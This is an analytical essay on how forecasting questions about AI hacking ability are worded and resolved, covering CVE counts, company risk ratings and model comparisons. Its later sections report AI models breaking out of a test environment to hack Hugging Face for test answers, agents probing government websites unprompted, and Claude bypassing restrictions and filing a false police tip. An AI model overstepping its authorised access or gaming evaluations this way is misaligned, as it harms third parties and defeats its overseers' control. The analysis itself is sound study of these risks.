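A narrower count by Epoch AI (2026) gives better evidence of AI's effect. It covers only high- and critical-severity records from 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Linux. These organisations published about 1,550 such records in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the highest monthly count was about 490, roughly a fifth of July's.

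This count leaves out VulnCheck, Patchstack and VulDB. It includes GitHub only for its own products, so GitHub's backlog of other people's notices can't explain the spike. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun giving selected partners access to their models to find flaws in important software. But Epoch AI cautions that more people were looking for bugs, which would raise the count even if the models had stayed the same.

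Severe flaws also became a larger share of the whole catalogue. In October 2026 it published 17,001 records, four times as many as in October 2025, and the number rated high or critical rose almost fivefold, from 1,718 to 8,492. Gamblin concluded in May that most of the growth was low-severity notices, but that no longer seems true.

Even this better measure could cause problems in a forecasting question, because its past values can change. When Epoch AI first published the June figure, it reported an increase of more than 3.5 times over the previous peak. It later revised that to "more than 3×", because organisations had rescored and amended older entries, which raised the previous peak from about 440 to about 490. A question that asked whether severe disclosures would exceed 3.5 times their previous peak could have resolved Yes in the summer and looked wrong a few weeks later. The question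 would need to state the date on which the resolver reads the data.

How much of the increase is due to AI is uncertain. Cornelißen cites The Register's interview with VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who said that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority" of what the firm sees. But VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The two claims are compatible, since many other people and firms use AI to search code, and AI use often doesn't appear in the credits. A question about credited records would resolve in the hundreds and a question about all records above 100,000, but the number of flaws that AI found is somewhere in between.

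The number of flaws found is also much larger than the number published. Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 severe flaws by May, over twenty times the number of records credited to it six months later. Some of those flaws may have records without a credit, and others may be waiting for a fix. One record can also cover several bugs. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 271 bugs that Mozilla patched in one Firefox release, but Mozilla published 176 records in the first four months of the year.

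People still have to check and fix what the models find. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that the count often dips because staff are on holiday or ill. Forecasting the total therefore partly means estimating how many reports those people can handle.

Most published flaws are never used in an attack, so the total can rise without a similar rise in hacking. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed stable. It had listed 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Google's count is far lower. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers found 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly number of disclosures more than doubled over those eight months. A question about "exploited vulnerabilities" would need to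 name one of these lists, and neither shows whether the attacker used AI.

### AI companies that issue the numbers

AI companies may soon affect the count more directly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA funds the CVE Program. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the program (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). OpenAI was already a CNA, but only for its own products. Under its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025), it issues CVE numbers for flaws that outsiders report in its systems.

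The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies goes further, because it covers other people's software. Several of its terms could raise the total. The 72-hour limit on waiting for someone else to issue a number should mean fewer vulnerabilities are held up. Any public disclosure that meets the programme's criteria should also get a record, however minor the flaw.

Other terms could reduce the count. Participants have to check for duplicates and supply evidence that others can reproduce. They also mustn't assign a number if attackers could reach the flaw only in an unsupported setup or one with no real security relevance. The programme also expects them to help coordinate the pace of disclosure, which might spread a large batch of discoveries over several months. It's hard to say which effect will be larger. After the trial, the programme may expand the pilot, change it or end it, and forecasts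 of the 2027 total have to account for that decision as well as the models' abilities.

The pilot also creates a conflict of interest for any question that uses the total to measure AI progress, because the companies being measured would issue some of the records. They could raise the count by disclosing more minor flaws, even if their models had not improved.

On the other hand, the pilot could make a more informative count possible. The credits field is optional, but every CVE record lists its CNA, so a resolver could count the records that participating AI companies issue for other people's software. That count would exclude Patchstack's records for WordPress plugins and GitHub's old notices. It would also exclude flaws that the companies' models find in Windows, Chrome, Safari and Linux, because the pilot bars participants from assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products whose makers are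 CNAs.

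## Questions settled by a company's risk rating or by comparison with a named model

Under the CVE pilot, AI companies would supply part of the evidence that forecasters count, but some questions depend on a company for all their evidence. The AI 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation score of Medium or higher" on cybersecurity. A Metaculus question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, used the same wording, drew eight forecasters and resolved Yes.

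The scores come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they need. Under the original version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four risk categories. A pre-mitigation score is a model's rating before OpenAI adds safeguards.

### The system card that settled it

The highest existing risk rating for cybersecurity was Low when the survey opened, according to Epoch AI, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would rise to Medium. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in the survey's May 2025 update that OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored Medium, which would have made the question pointless. They seem to have mixed up cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats).

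The answer came on 25 February 2025, in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that investigates topics online. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 public CTF challenges, scored by pass@12. Without web access, the model solved 82% of the high school challenges, 55% of the collegiate ones and 47% of the professional ones. With web access it solved 92%, 91% and 70%, partly because it found published solutions. Both sets of results passed OpenAI's indicator for Medium but not for High. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then rated the model Medium, making it the first model to receive that rating for cybersecurity.

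The question requires a pre-mitigation score, but the card's Medium ratings are "post-mitigation". The resolver has to infer that a model rated Medium with its safeguards would rate at least Medium without them, which is safe to infer because safeguards don't make a model better at hacking.

### If the scale had changed first

Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed the level named in the question. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept only High and Critical, dropping "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, says only that the two models don't reach High in any category.

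If OpenAI had made the change before February, the card for deep research would presumably have said the same, and the resolver would have had three options. One was to read "Medium or higher" as High or Critical, the only levels left. The answer would then have been No, by a narrow margin. On 10 December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI was preparing as though each new model could reach High. The first model it classified as High, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the deadline.

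The resolver could instead have checked new test results against the old standard for Medium. That might have produced a Yes, but the rating would have been the resolver's, not one "reported by OpenAI". Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025. OpenAI's deep research model had scored much higher on professional challenges that February, so the tests probably differed.

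Version 2 removed the persuasion category, so the organisers resolved the survey's question on it as N/A.

Version 2 kept biological and chemical threats as a category but moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of research topics. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as Ambiguous. But the final results published by Epoch AI list it as a Yes, because GPT-5.2 seemed to give non-experts enough help to meet the old definition of High. The identically worded question on Metaculus was still unresolved in July 2026, with a forecast of 10%, although it was scheduled to resolve on 1 January.

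Even the cybersecurity question wasn't resolved everywhere. The copy that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had on Metaculus was still open at 90% in June 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI published the card. Someone who found that page could easily have thought the outcome was in doubt.

### Ratings that stop short of a Yes

*When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), a Metaculus question from July 2025 that fits the new scale, asks for the dates of the first High and the first Critical rating on cybersecurity. Its only forecaster expected High on 20 April 2026 and Critical on 23 April 2027. Manifold's related market, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, is about AI self-improvement and cites version 2 of the framework by date. Traders can therefore look up the intended definition even if OpenAI rewrites it, though OpenAI is not obliged to keep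 reporting on the old scale.

OpenAI's wording has since made "achieved" harder to apply. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with "mitigations for High capability" in cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card describes a model the company is "treating as" High. Under the framework, staff can start work on safeguards before anyone formally decides that a model has crossed a threshold. A strict resolver could therefore argue that these cards report a precaution and not an achievement, though most people would probably accept them as evidence that a model had achieved High.

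"Critical" leaves more room for argument. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could say this whether it thought the chance was 5% or 60%, so the statement shouldn't count as a report that Astra reached Critical, though a headline could easily give that impression.

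### How far to trust a company's rating

A company can test versions of its model that outsiders rarely see, including ones without the usual safety training. It also employs people who know how to get the best performance from the model. The result appears in a dated document, and a resolver can check it in a minute or two, well within Metaculus' 15-minute limit. No one resolving the question had to work out what deep research could do.

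But OpenAI is grading itself. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group's decision reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. A higher rating also places more restrictions on the company. The old rules allowed the release of a model rated Medium after mitigation, but not one rated High. Under the new rules, a High model needs strong safeguards before release, and if a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Self-interest, a small worry for a question about Medium, is therefore a much larger one for a question about Critical.

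Epoch AI suggests that respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport risk. Three of the survey's four risk ratings rose, and the fourth disappeared along with its category. Two rose only from Low to Medium, which did OpenAI little harm, so the rise to High on CBRN is better evidence that the company was reporting honestly. A company can also have an incentive to overstate risk, because calling its model dangerous advertises how capable it is.

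A No resolution is also weak evidence. The High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this is vague, and that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automated anything. OpenAI also promises to publish its findings only for major deployments, and may redact them. An unreleased model could therefore reach a threshold without forecasters hearing about it, although OpenAI did speak publicly about Astra before releasing it.

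Risk ratings work well for resolving questions but measure ability only roughly. They show when a company decided that a model needed more safeguards, which may be months before or after the model acquired the relevant ability.

### Comparable to Mythos

A question can also use a company's model as the standard for comparison, as Manifold's *Stephen Casper* market does with Mythos. Casper, an AI safety researcher, predicted that a comparable system would be widely available by the end of 2026. The market stood at 90% on 17 June.

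The system must match what Mythos had demonstrated by April 2026 in finding flaws, writing exploits and carrying out attacks. The criteria also require wide recognition by "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus", and the "or" suggests any one of these is enough. A paid service counts as widely available. If the comparison is unclear, the resolver looks for a consensus among security researchers, AI safety organisations and major technical publications. If there is none, the resolver goes by the balance of the evidence.

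The criteria include no benchmark or margin, so "comparable" could be interpreted in many ways. The AI-written description doesn't mention Anthropic and calls Mythos a "capability-demonstration project or system".

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already a strong candidate by the end of April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a set of narrow hacking tasks. It solved 71.4% of the expert-level ones, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and about 50% for two other recent models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

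Benchmarks may not settle the matter, because experts interpret the same scores differently. Epoch AI describes sceptics who cite GPT-5.5's similar results as a reason to think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do. Someone who believes Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits could instead conclude that the benchmarks fail to capture that advance. On that view, GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview's scores without matching its abilities, which are what the market question concerns.

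The model used for comparison also changed. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and had also beaten the second. GPT-5.5 now had 3 successes in 10 on the first network. That difference is weak evidence that Mythos was better, because two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The result on the second network is stronger evidence. The phrase "as of April 2026" probably excludes the newer version, but a resolver who takes "Mythos" to mean the latest version could decide that GPT-5.5 no longer qualifies.

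Anthropic's own releases also make the word "system" ambiguous. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the two are the same underlying model, except that Fable has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.1 qualifies if "system" means the underlying model, but if it means the product customers get, the answer depends on how much hacking work the safeguards block. Anthropic warned that making a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 generally available "comes with risks", so it evidently doesn't regard the public version as equivalent in practice.

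Commentators disagree more sharply about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies believe it is no longer possible to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models tend to keep pace with closed models on key benchmarks but work less robustly as agents in varied situations.

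| Candidate | Benchmarks | Experts | Widely available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, in AISI's first comparison | Divided on what the scores show | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Presumably Yes | Presumably Yes | No: vetted organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Depends on the safeguards | Depends on the safeguards | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Close on some | Divided | Yes |

The market needs only one system to qualify, and there is a good case that GPT-5.5 does, so Yes is the most natural resolution. If that is right, most of the 10% chance the market gave to No in June reflected doubt about the resolver, not about AI.

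### A name, a tier or a score

The outcome of a question about Mythos can also depend on what Anthropic names a model. Kalshi is an American exchange where people bet real money, and the September announcement affected two of its markets differently. One was on when Anthropic would release its next model in the Mythos tier, including those branded Fable, and it resolved Yes that afternoon. The other required a public release of a model called Mythos. It stayed open, and Hari put its chance of a Yes by the end of the year at 15% to 24%. GPT-5.5 doesn't count in either market, however well it hacks. The rules of the second market, as shown on Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, although the market is about an Anthropic model.

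Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* lists benchmark scores, which avoids arguments over whether a model is "comparable". A public model must equal Mythos Preview's listed scores on at least three of five coding benchmarks, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. These scores stay the same when Anthropic updates its model. Only results on the official leaderboards count, so a model that nobody submits to them can't qualify.

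As an exception, the market resolves without any scores if Anthropic publicly releases Mythos Preview or a model it explicitly presents as an equally capable successor. Traders could argue that this exception applied when Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but they would again have to interpret how Anthropic describes its products.

### A repair that nobody announces

The Manifold market on whether GPT-5.3-Codex or a successor would "independently" repair its own code by July 2026 depends on something that could happen entirely inside OpenAI, whereas outsiders can see the ratings a company publishes and the products it releases.

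The model must also validate its repair "without human verification". A careful company would have an engineer check a change to critical code, and that check would make the question resolve No. Taken literally, the condition is almost impossible to meet, because OpenAI could hardly announce the repair without someone confirming that it worked. A sensible resolver would ask only whether the model put the repair in place before a human checked it.

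The market accepts official statements from OpenAI or "credible technical documentation". Without either by the deadline, it resolves No. Its price of 10% in February therefore combined two estimates:

P(Yes) = P(repair) × P(public record | repair)

A trader who gave the repair a 50% chance and thought OpenAI would document one such repair in five would estimate a 10% chance of Yes. So would a trader who gave the repair a 10% chance and was certain OpenAI would document it. These traders have very different views of the model, but the outcome can't show which view is right, because the market resolves No both when there is no repair and when a repair goes unreported.

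The first view is at least plausible, because OpenAI's team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. The model may well have repaired a serious flaw during that work, and staff would have had little reason to record whether anyone had helped. "Own codebase" is also unclear for a language model, which consists mostly of learned numbers rather than written code.

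The default to No makes the market easy to resolve, which is better than leaving it open indefinitely. But the title should then refer to OpenAI *reporting* such a repair. Manifold's *Will OpenAI broadly release a dedicated Cyber model to Trusted Access users* is more explicit about this. It requires an official OpenAI source to say by 30 September 2026 that approved users can generally get the model, and third-party reports don't count. It also specifies what happens if OpenAI renames the model or the programme.

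Relying on a company's words is still risky. One trader in that market put the chance of a Yes at about 70% and thought the clearest way it could resolve No was if OpenAI opened up access but still described it as restricted. But customers would at least notice a wide release and could press OpenAI to acknowledge it, whereas nobody outside the company would notice a repair to its training code.

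## Questions on AI systems breaking into real computers

A break-in has a victim who can report it even if the AI's maker doesn't, unlike a quiet repair inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it suspected an AI agent had carried out on its own. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Hugging Face learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were responsible.

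People still disagree about how much of a break-in to attribute to the AI, and question writers have handled this in very different ways. One Metaculus question relies almost entirely on the word "independently". A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepts almost any use of AI but sets two demanding conditions, one on who carried out the attack and one on what stopped working.

### The Metaculus question and its copy

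Metaculus question 16014 asks whether, before 2033, an AI will "be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access" to a computer system other than its own. The forecast was 95% in June 2025, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023).

Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* copies that question, which stood at 88% in April 2025. It links to Metaculus and gives a few paragraphs of background, but no resolution criteria. The background emphasizes actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted and that people usually consider wrong. It mentions a 2018 attack in which an AI controlled a network of hijacked computers and a hacker got access to the data of over 3 million TaskRabbit users. It adds that nobody had yet reported an AI doing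 such a thing "independently (ie. without human guidance)".

Traders have to treat the bracketed words as the definition, although that wording comes from a summary of past events. They also have to guess whether the copy's creator will follow Metaculus' answer or decide separately. The two sites could easily reach different answers about the same break-in.

Trading on the Manifold copy was due to stop around the end of 2029, three years before the deadline in the title. A trader asked why and was told that the date matched Metaculus' and could be moved. On Metaculus, the close date only ends forecasting, so a break-in in 2031 would still count. A Manifold creator who resolved the market as soon as trading ended might resolve it No three years too early.

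The long wait may also have held the price down. Someone who paid 0.88 mana for a Yes share in April 2025 and received 1 mana at the end of 2029 would earn less than 3% a year, so traders who agreed with Metaculus' 95% forecast had little reason to bid the price up that far.

A version with a much shorter deadline, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), opened on 9 December 2024, closed a day later and covered reports before 2025. Its 29 forecasters gave a 5% chance, and it resolved No. The title has no start date, so unless the criteria set one, the resolver must have thought that no earlier report, including the TaskRabbit case, qualified either. The 5% was less dismissive than it looks, because a constant 5% risk every three weeks would make a qualifying report more likely than not within a year.

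### What "independently" can mean

OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* explains that the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and looked for a way to reach them. One model combined stolen credentials with zero-days to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

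OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment, and had told them to use "complex attack paths". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told O'Brien that this wasn't an AI going rogue, since people had chosen to switch off safeguards and the AI had followed its instructions. That is a reasonable argument for holding OpenAI responsible, but it is less convincing as a reading of the forecasting question. OpenAI told its models to hack but didn't tell them to hack Hugging Face, and if any human decision in the background disqualifies an AI, no AI can ever qualify.

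The question also requires only that someone *report* an independent break-in. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, described the attack as technology acting "on its own, without human guidance", almost exactly the Manifold copy's definition. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* also describes the models as acting independently. A resolver who goes by credible reports should probably answer Yes, but one who thinks the reports must also be correct has to decide whether Cools is right.

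Other questions define autonomy more precisely, and their definitions conflict:

- Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market on scams requires confirmation that nobody explicitly told the AI to scam people or do anything else illegal.
- Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market on self-replication requires only that the AI's spread to 50 or more devices doesn't rely on continued human control. A criminal could presumably start it and walk away.
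- Manifold's *MIT AI Risk Initiative* market requires an AI to gain access "on its own initiative", without a direct human instruction to break in.

The third definition fits the Hugging Face case well, but the case may not meet that market's other conditions. The AI must be a deployed system, while OpenAI's models were in a test. The AI must also get into something dangerous, such as the controls of a power grid or a private store of severe exploits. A trader could argue that the answers to a hacking test count as such a store, but that would be a weak argument.

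An AI that hacks when nobody has mentioned hacking is a clearer example of independence. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's systems had been "hacking and trying to break into" government and university websites without instructions to do so. In the May case, people had asked only for simple data retrieval. But an attempted break-in doesn't necessarily mean the agent "gained" access, so a resolver would need to know which attempts succeeded.

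Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) refers to systems "outside its designated environment" rather than using the word "independently". In July 2025, its 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance of the event by the end of January 2027. Going by the title's wording, the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, two years before the median. Nobody disputes that the models left the test environment, though people can argue about what they intended.

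### Access, reports and the law

"Unauthorised access" seems more straightforward, but it also has borderline cases. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests in May 2026, according to Willison (2026). In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it found login details in a public code repository. Most resolvers would presumably count those two as unauthorised, since publishing a password doesn't give others permission to use it, though someone might argue that it does.

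Google confirmed these break-ins months after they happened. The answer to a question with a deadline of 1 July 2026 could therefore depend on whether the break-in or the report had to happen by then. Question 16014 uses the words "be reported", which suggests that the date of the report counts.

Reports may also depend on whether companies search their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had entered three organisations' systems, or one incident for every 47,000 runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Anthropic disclosed another incident in September. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) quotes The Register as saying that it would be a crime if a person had done it.

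Waiting for a court to confirm that access was unauthorised would be a mistake. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no American court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI causes an intrusion. Lawyers could instead argue that the people who ran the model were reckless, for example because they had disabled its safeguards. If a court agreed, its ruling would establish that a crime took place, but traders could also cite it as proof that humans were responsible and the AI wasn't independent.

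### One attack, three conditions

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has far more detailed criteria. It covered disruption to critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to meet conditions on its use of AI, its attribution and the disruption it caused. Sixty-seven forecasters took part between 19 December 2025 and the deadline. Their final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

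The AI condition is easy to meet. AI must have played a substantial part in the attack, but the listed examples include writing phishing emails. A credible report describing the attack as "AI-assisted", or using a similar term, is also enough, so the resolver doesn't need to find out what the AI did. The question's background cites a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year.

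Earlier questions required different degrees of AI involvement. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* required a large language model (LLM) to be used "in some important way" before 30 September 2024. It had a forecast of 35% and resolved No. Manifold's *By 2025 a large scale hacking* required the model to do most of the technical work in attacks that cost their targets more than $10 million, and stood at 16% in September 2024. An attack by human hackers using AI-written phishing emails could meet RAND's AI condition but would not meet Manifold's, and people could dispute whether it met Metaculus'.

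RAND's attribution condition requires a government, a major security firm, a large technology company's security division or a similar body to link the attack to a state. The link doesn't have to be certain. If the attackers belong to a group on a recognised list of suspected state hackers, nobody has to confirm that a state sponsored this particular attack. But all the conditions had to be met before 1 July, so if a June attack shut down a port and investigators didn't name the attackers until August, the question would still resolve No.

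The disruption must affect the normal working of infrastructure, which RAND defines broadly enough to include hospitals, banks, farms and government networks. A two-hour outage can be enough. Blocked attacks don't count, and neither do disruptions caused solely by defensive measures, such as a company shutting down its own systems to prevent an attack.

The country list excludes some of the most likely places for such an attack. Ukraine isn't in the G20, though the question's background mentions 4,315 cyberattacks there in 2024, when Russian attacks on the country rose by nearly 70%. An attack on Ukraine's power grid would count only if it also disrupted infrastructure in a listed country, whether or not that country was the intended target. Russia is on the list, so a Ukrainian state attack on Russian railways could have resolved the question Yes.

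### Stolen data on both lists

RAND lists "data theft affecting operations or services" as an example of disruption, but excludes "data breaches without operational disruption" and pure espionage. These rules are consistent if the theft itself has to interfere with the victim's work, but many cases fall between them.

Suppose state hackers copy a hospital's patient records. The hospital stays open but takes its booking system offline for a day to look for intruders, and the clean-up costs $2 million. One could argue for a Yes because the theft affected a service and the loss exceeded $1 million, which is another of RAND's examples of disruption. But the criteria exclude disruptions caused "solely" by defensive measures, so one could also argue for a No because the hospital itself turned off the system. The resolver would have to decide whether the hackers or the hospital caused the lost day.

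The disruption condition matters because states often hack to spy. The question's background describes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that compromised at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Those breaches would easily meet the attribution condition, but they wouldn't count as disruption unless the phone networks had also stopped working properly.

### Reading a forecast with several conditions

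When a question's criteria are conjunctive, meaning one event has to meet all of them, a Yes can be unlikely even if each is often met separately. Criminals disrupt hospitals, states steal secrets and both use AI, but the RAND question required a single attack with all three features.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecast was 20% on 12 January 2026. It can be split into two parts:

P(Yes) = P(state-attributed disruption) × P(AI label | state-attributed disruption)

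If forecasters thought that such an attack would be labelled as AI 80% of the time, their forecast implied a 25% chance of the attack itself. Removing the AI requirement from the question would have raised the forecast by only five points. If they expected the label only a third of the time, their forecast implied a 60% chance of the attack. As with the market on OpenAI's code repair, the published number is consistent with either belief.

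By mid-February the forecast had fallen to 15%. If the daily risk had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would alone have reduced it to about 16%, so forecasters probably hadn't learned much. The forecast was still 4% at the close, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. Some forecasters may have forgotten to update, and others may have worried that staff would count something that had already happened.

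An older question shows how far extra conditions can lower a forecast. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), on Metaculus, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. That resolution was correct, but it was weak evidence about AI's hacking ability because few cyberattacks of any kind do $1 billion of damage to infrastructure.

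### Four incidents under both questions

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. According to RAND's background, the AI found ways in, exploited them and extracted data with minimal human help. In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day that AI had helped develop. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

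The table applies both questions to these incidents and to the Hugging Face break-in. It ignores RAND's deadline, which the last two missed.

| Incident | Independent? (Metaculus) | Unauthorised access? (Metaculus) | AI-enabled? (RAND) | State actor? (RAND) | Disruption? (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Probably No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it was only spying |
| AI-developed zero-day | No | Not by itself | Yes, if someone uses it in an attack | Only if someone names one | Not by itself |
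| Hugging Face | Probably Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Claude on real websites | Yes, on most readings | Depends on the site | Yes, if it counts as an attack | No | Probably No |

The espionage campaign comes closest to meeting both sets of criteria. The AI did nearly all the work and needed little human control once it had started, and a resolver who looked for the word "autonomously" in news reports might accept the campaign as independent. But a state group was using the AI to spy, so the campaign fails any definition that excludes instructions to break in. It also doesn't fit the Manifold copy's focus on actions that people hadn't predicted.

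Google's report concerns an earlier stage of an attack, developing an exploit, which someone can do without breaking into a computer. The questions about credit for discoveries also cover work that requires no break-in, such as an AI finding a flaw and helping to fix it. For RAND's question, investigators would also have needed to connect the exploit to a state and to a disruption.

In most of the cases that Anthropic reported in October, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This was probably unauthorised access if the restriction was a login page, but many people wouldn't call it a break-in if the restriction was a notice asking automated visitors to stay away. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. That is alarming, but a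 tip form is meant for strangers to use, so submitting one doesn't require access to anything private.

No incident in the table clearly satisfies both questions. The Metaculus question is about an AI that acts without human guidance, while RAND's requires a state behind the attack. An attack that counts for one will therefore usually not count for the other, though a state's AI could satisfy both by causing damage its operators never intended. Forecasters could put "AI hacking risk" at 95% on one site and 4% on another without disagreeing.

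### Measuring losses instead

If a question measures total harm, nobody has to decide whether AI helped with any particular crime. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked AI experts how much money victims would report losing to cybercrime. The question relies on the FBI's published total, which was nearly $21 billion for 2025, about twice the 2022 figure.

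AI enters the question through two scenarios, one with slow progress through 2030 and one with rapid progress. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The difference in 2031 is $24 billion, or 52%, which gives a rough idea of how much the experts think faster AI progress would add to cybercrime. Only one scenario can happen, so nobody will be able to check the difference itself. Someone will also have to decide which scenario the world most resembles before scoring the forecasts.

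This design measures crime better than break-ins. Many of the experts expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the losses, and scammers can use those without hacking anything. The FBI's total also excludes harm that nobody reports as a financial loss. If AI agents broke into hundreds of companies to cheat on tests, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the total might not change.

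## Who settles a question, and what happens when the wording fails

After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, somebody has to notice the report, compare it with a question's criteria and declare an answer. Each platform gives that job to different people. When the wording doesn't fit what happened, they also have to decide whether to explain the criteria, rewrite them, annul the question, or choose an answer between Yes and No.

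### From the first report to the payout

Metaculus administrators decide how a question resolves, except on the rare questions with a Resolution Council. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide forbids criteria that reserve the decision for the question's author or another member of the community. Any forecaster can still bring evidence to the administrators, such as a software maker's notice that seems to credit an AI with finding a flaw, by linking to it in a comment and tagging them. Metaculus asks people not to do this more than once a week about the same question.

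If the answer became clear before the scheduled close, an administrator can change the closing time to an earlier point, when the answer was still uncertain. Scores then cover only the period up to that point, so forecasters can't earn points by entering 99% after reading the news.

Forecasters can object to a resolution, and Metaculus will change it if it was wrong given the information available at the time. Complaints about unclear criteria need stronger evidence if they come after a question has closed, unless someone raised the problem earlier. It is therefore better to ask about a missing start date or an undefined "autonomously" while the question is open.

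On Manifold, traders post evidence in the comments, the question's creator decides the outcome, and the site pays the winners. Manifold's *FAQ* tells people to take disputes to the moderators, but the moderators let any defensible reading stand, so an appeal about what counts as an AI's "own analysis" will usually fail.

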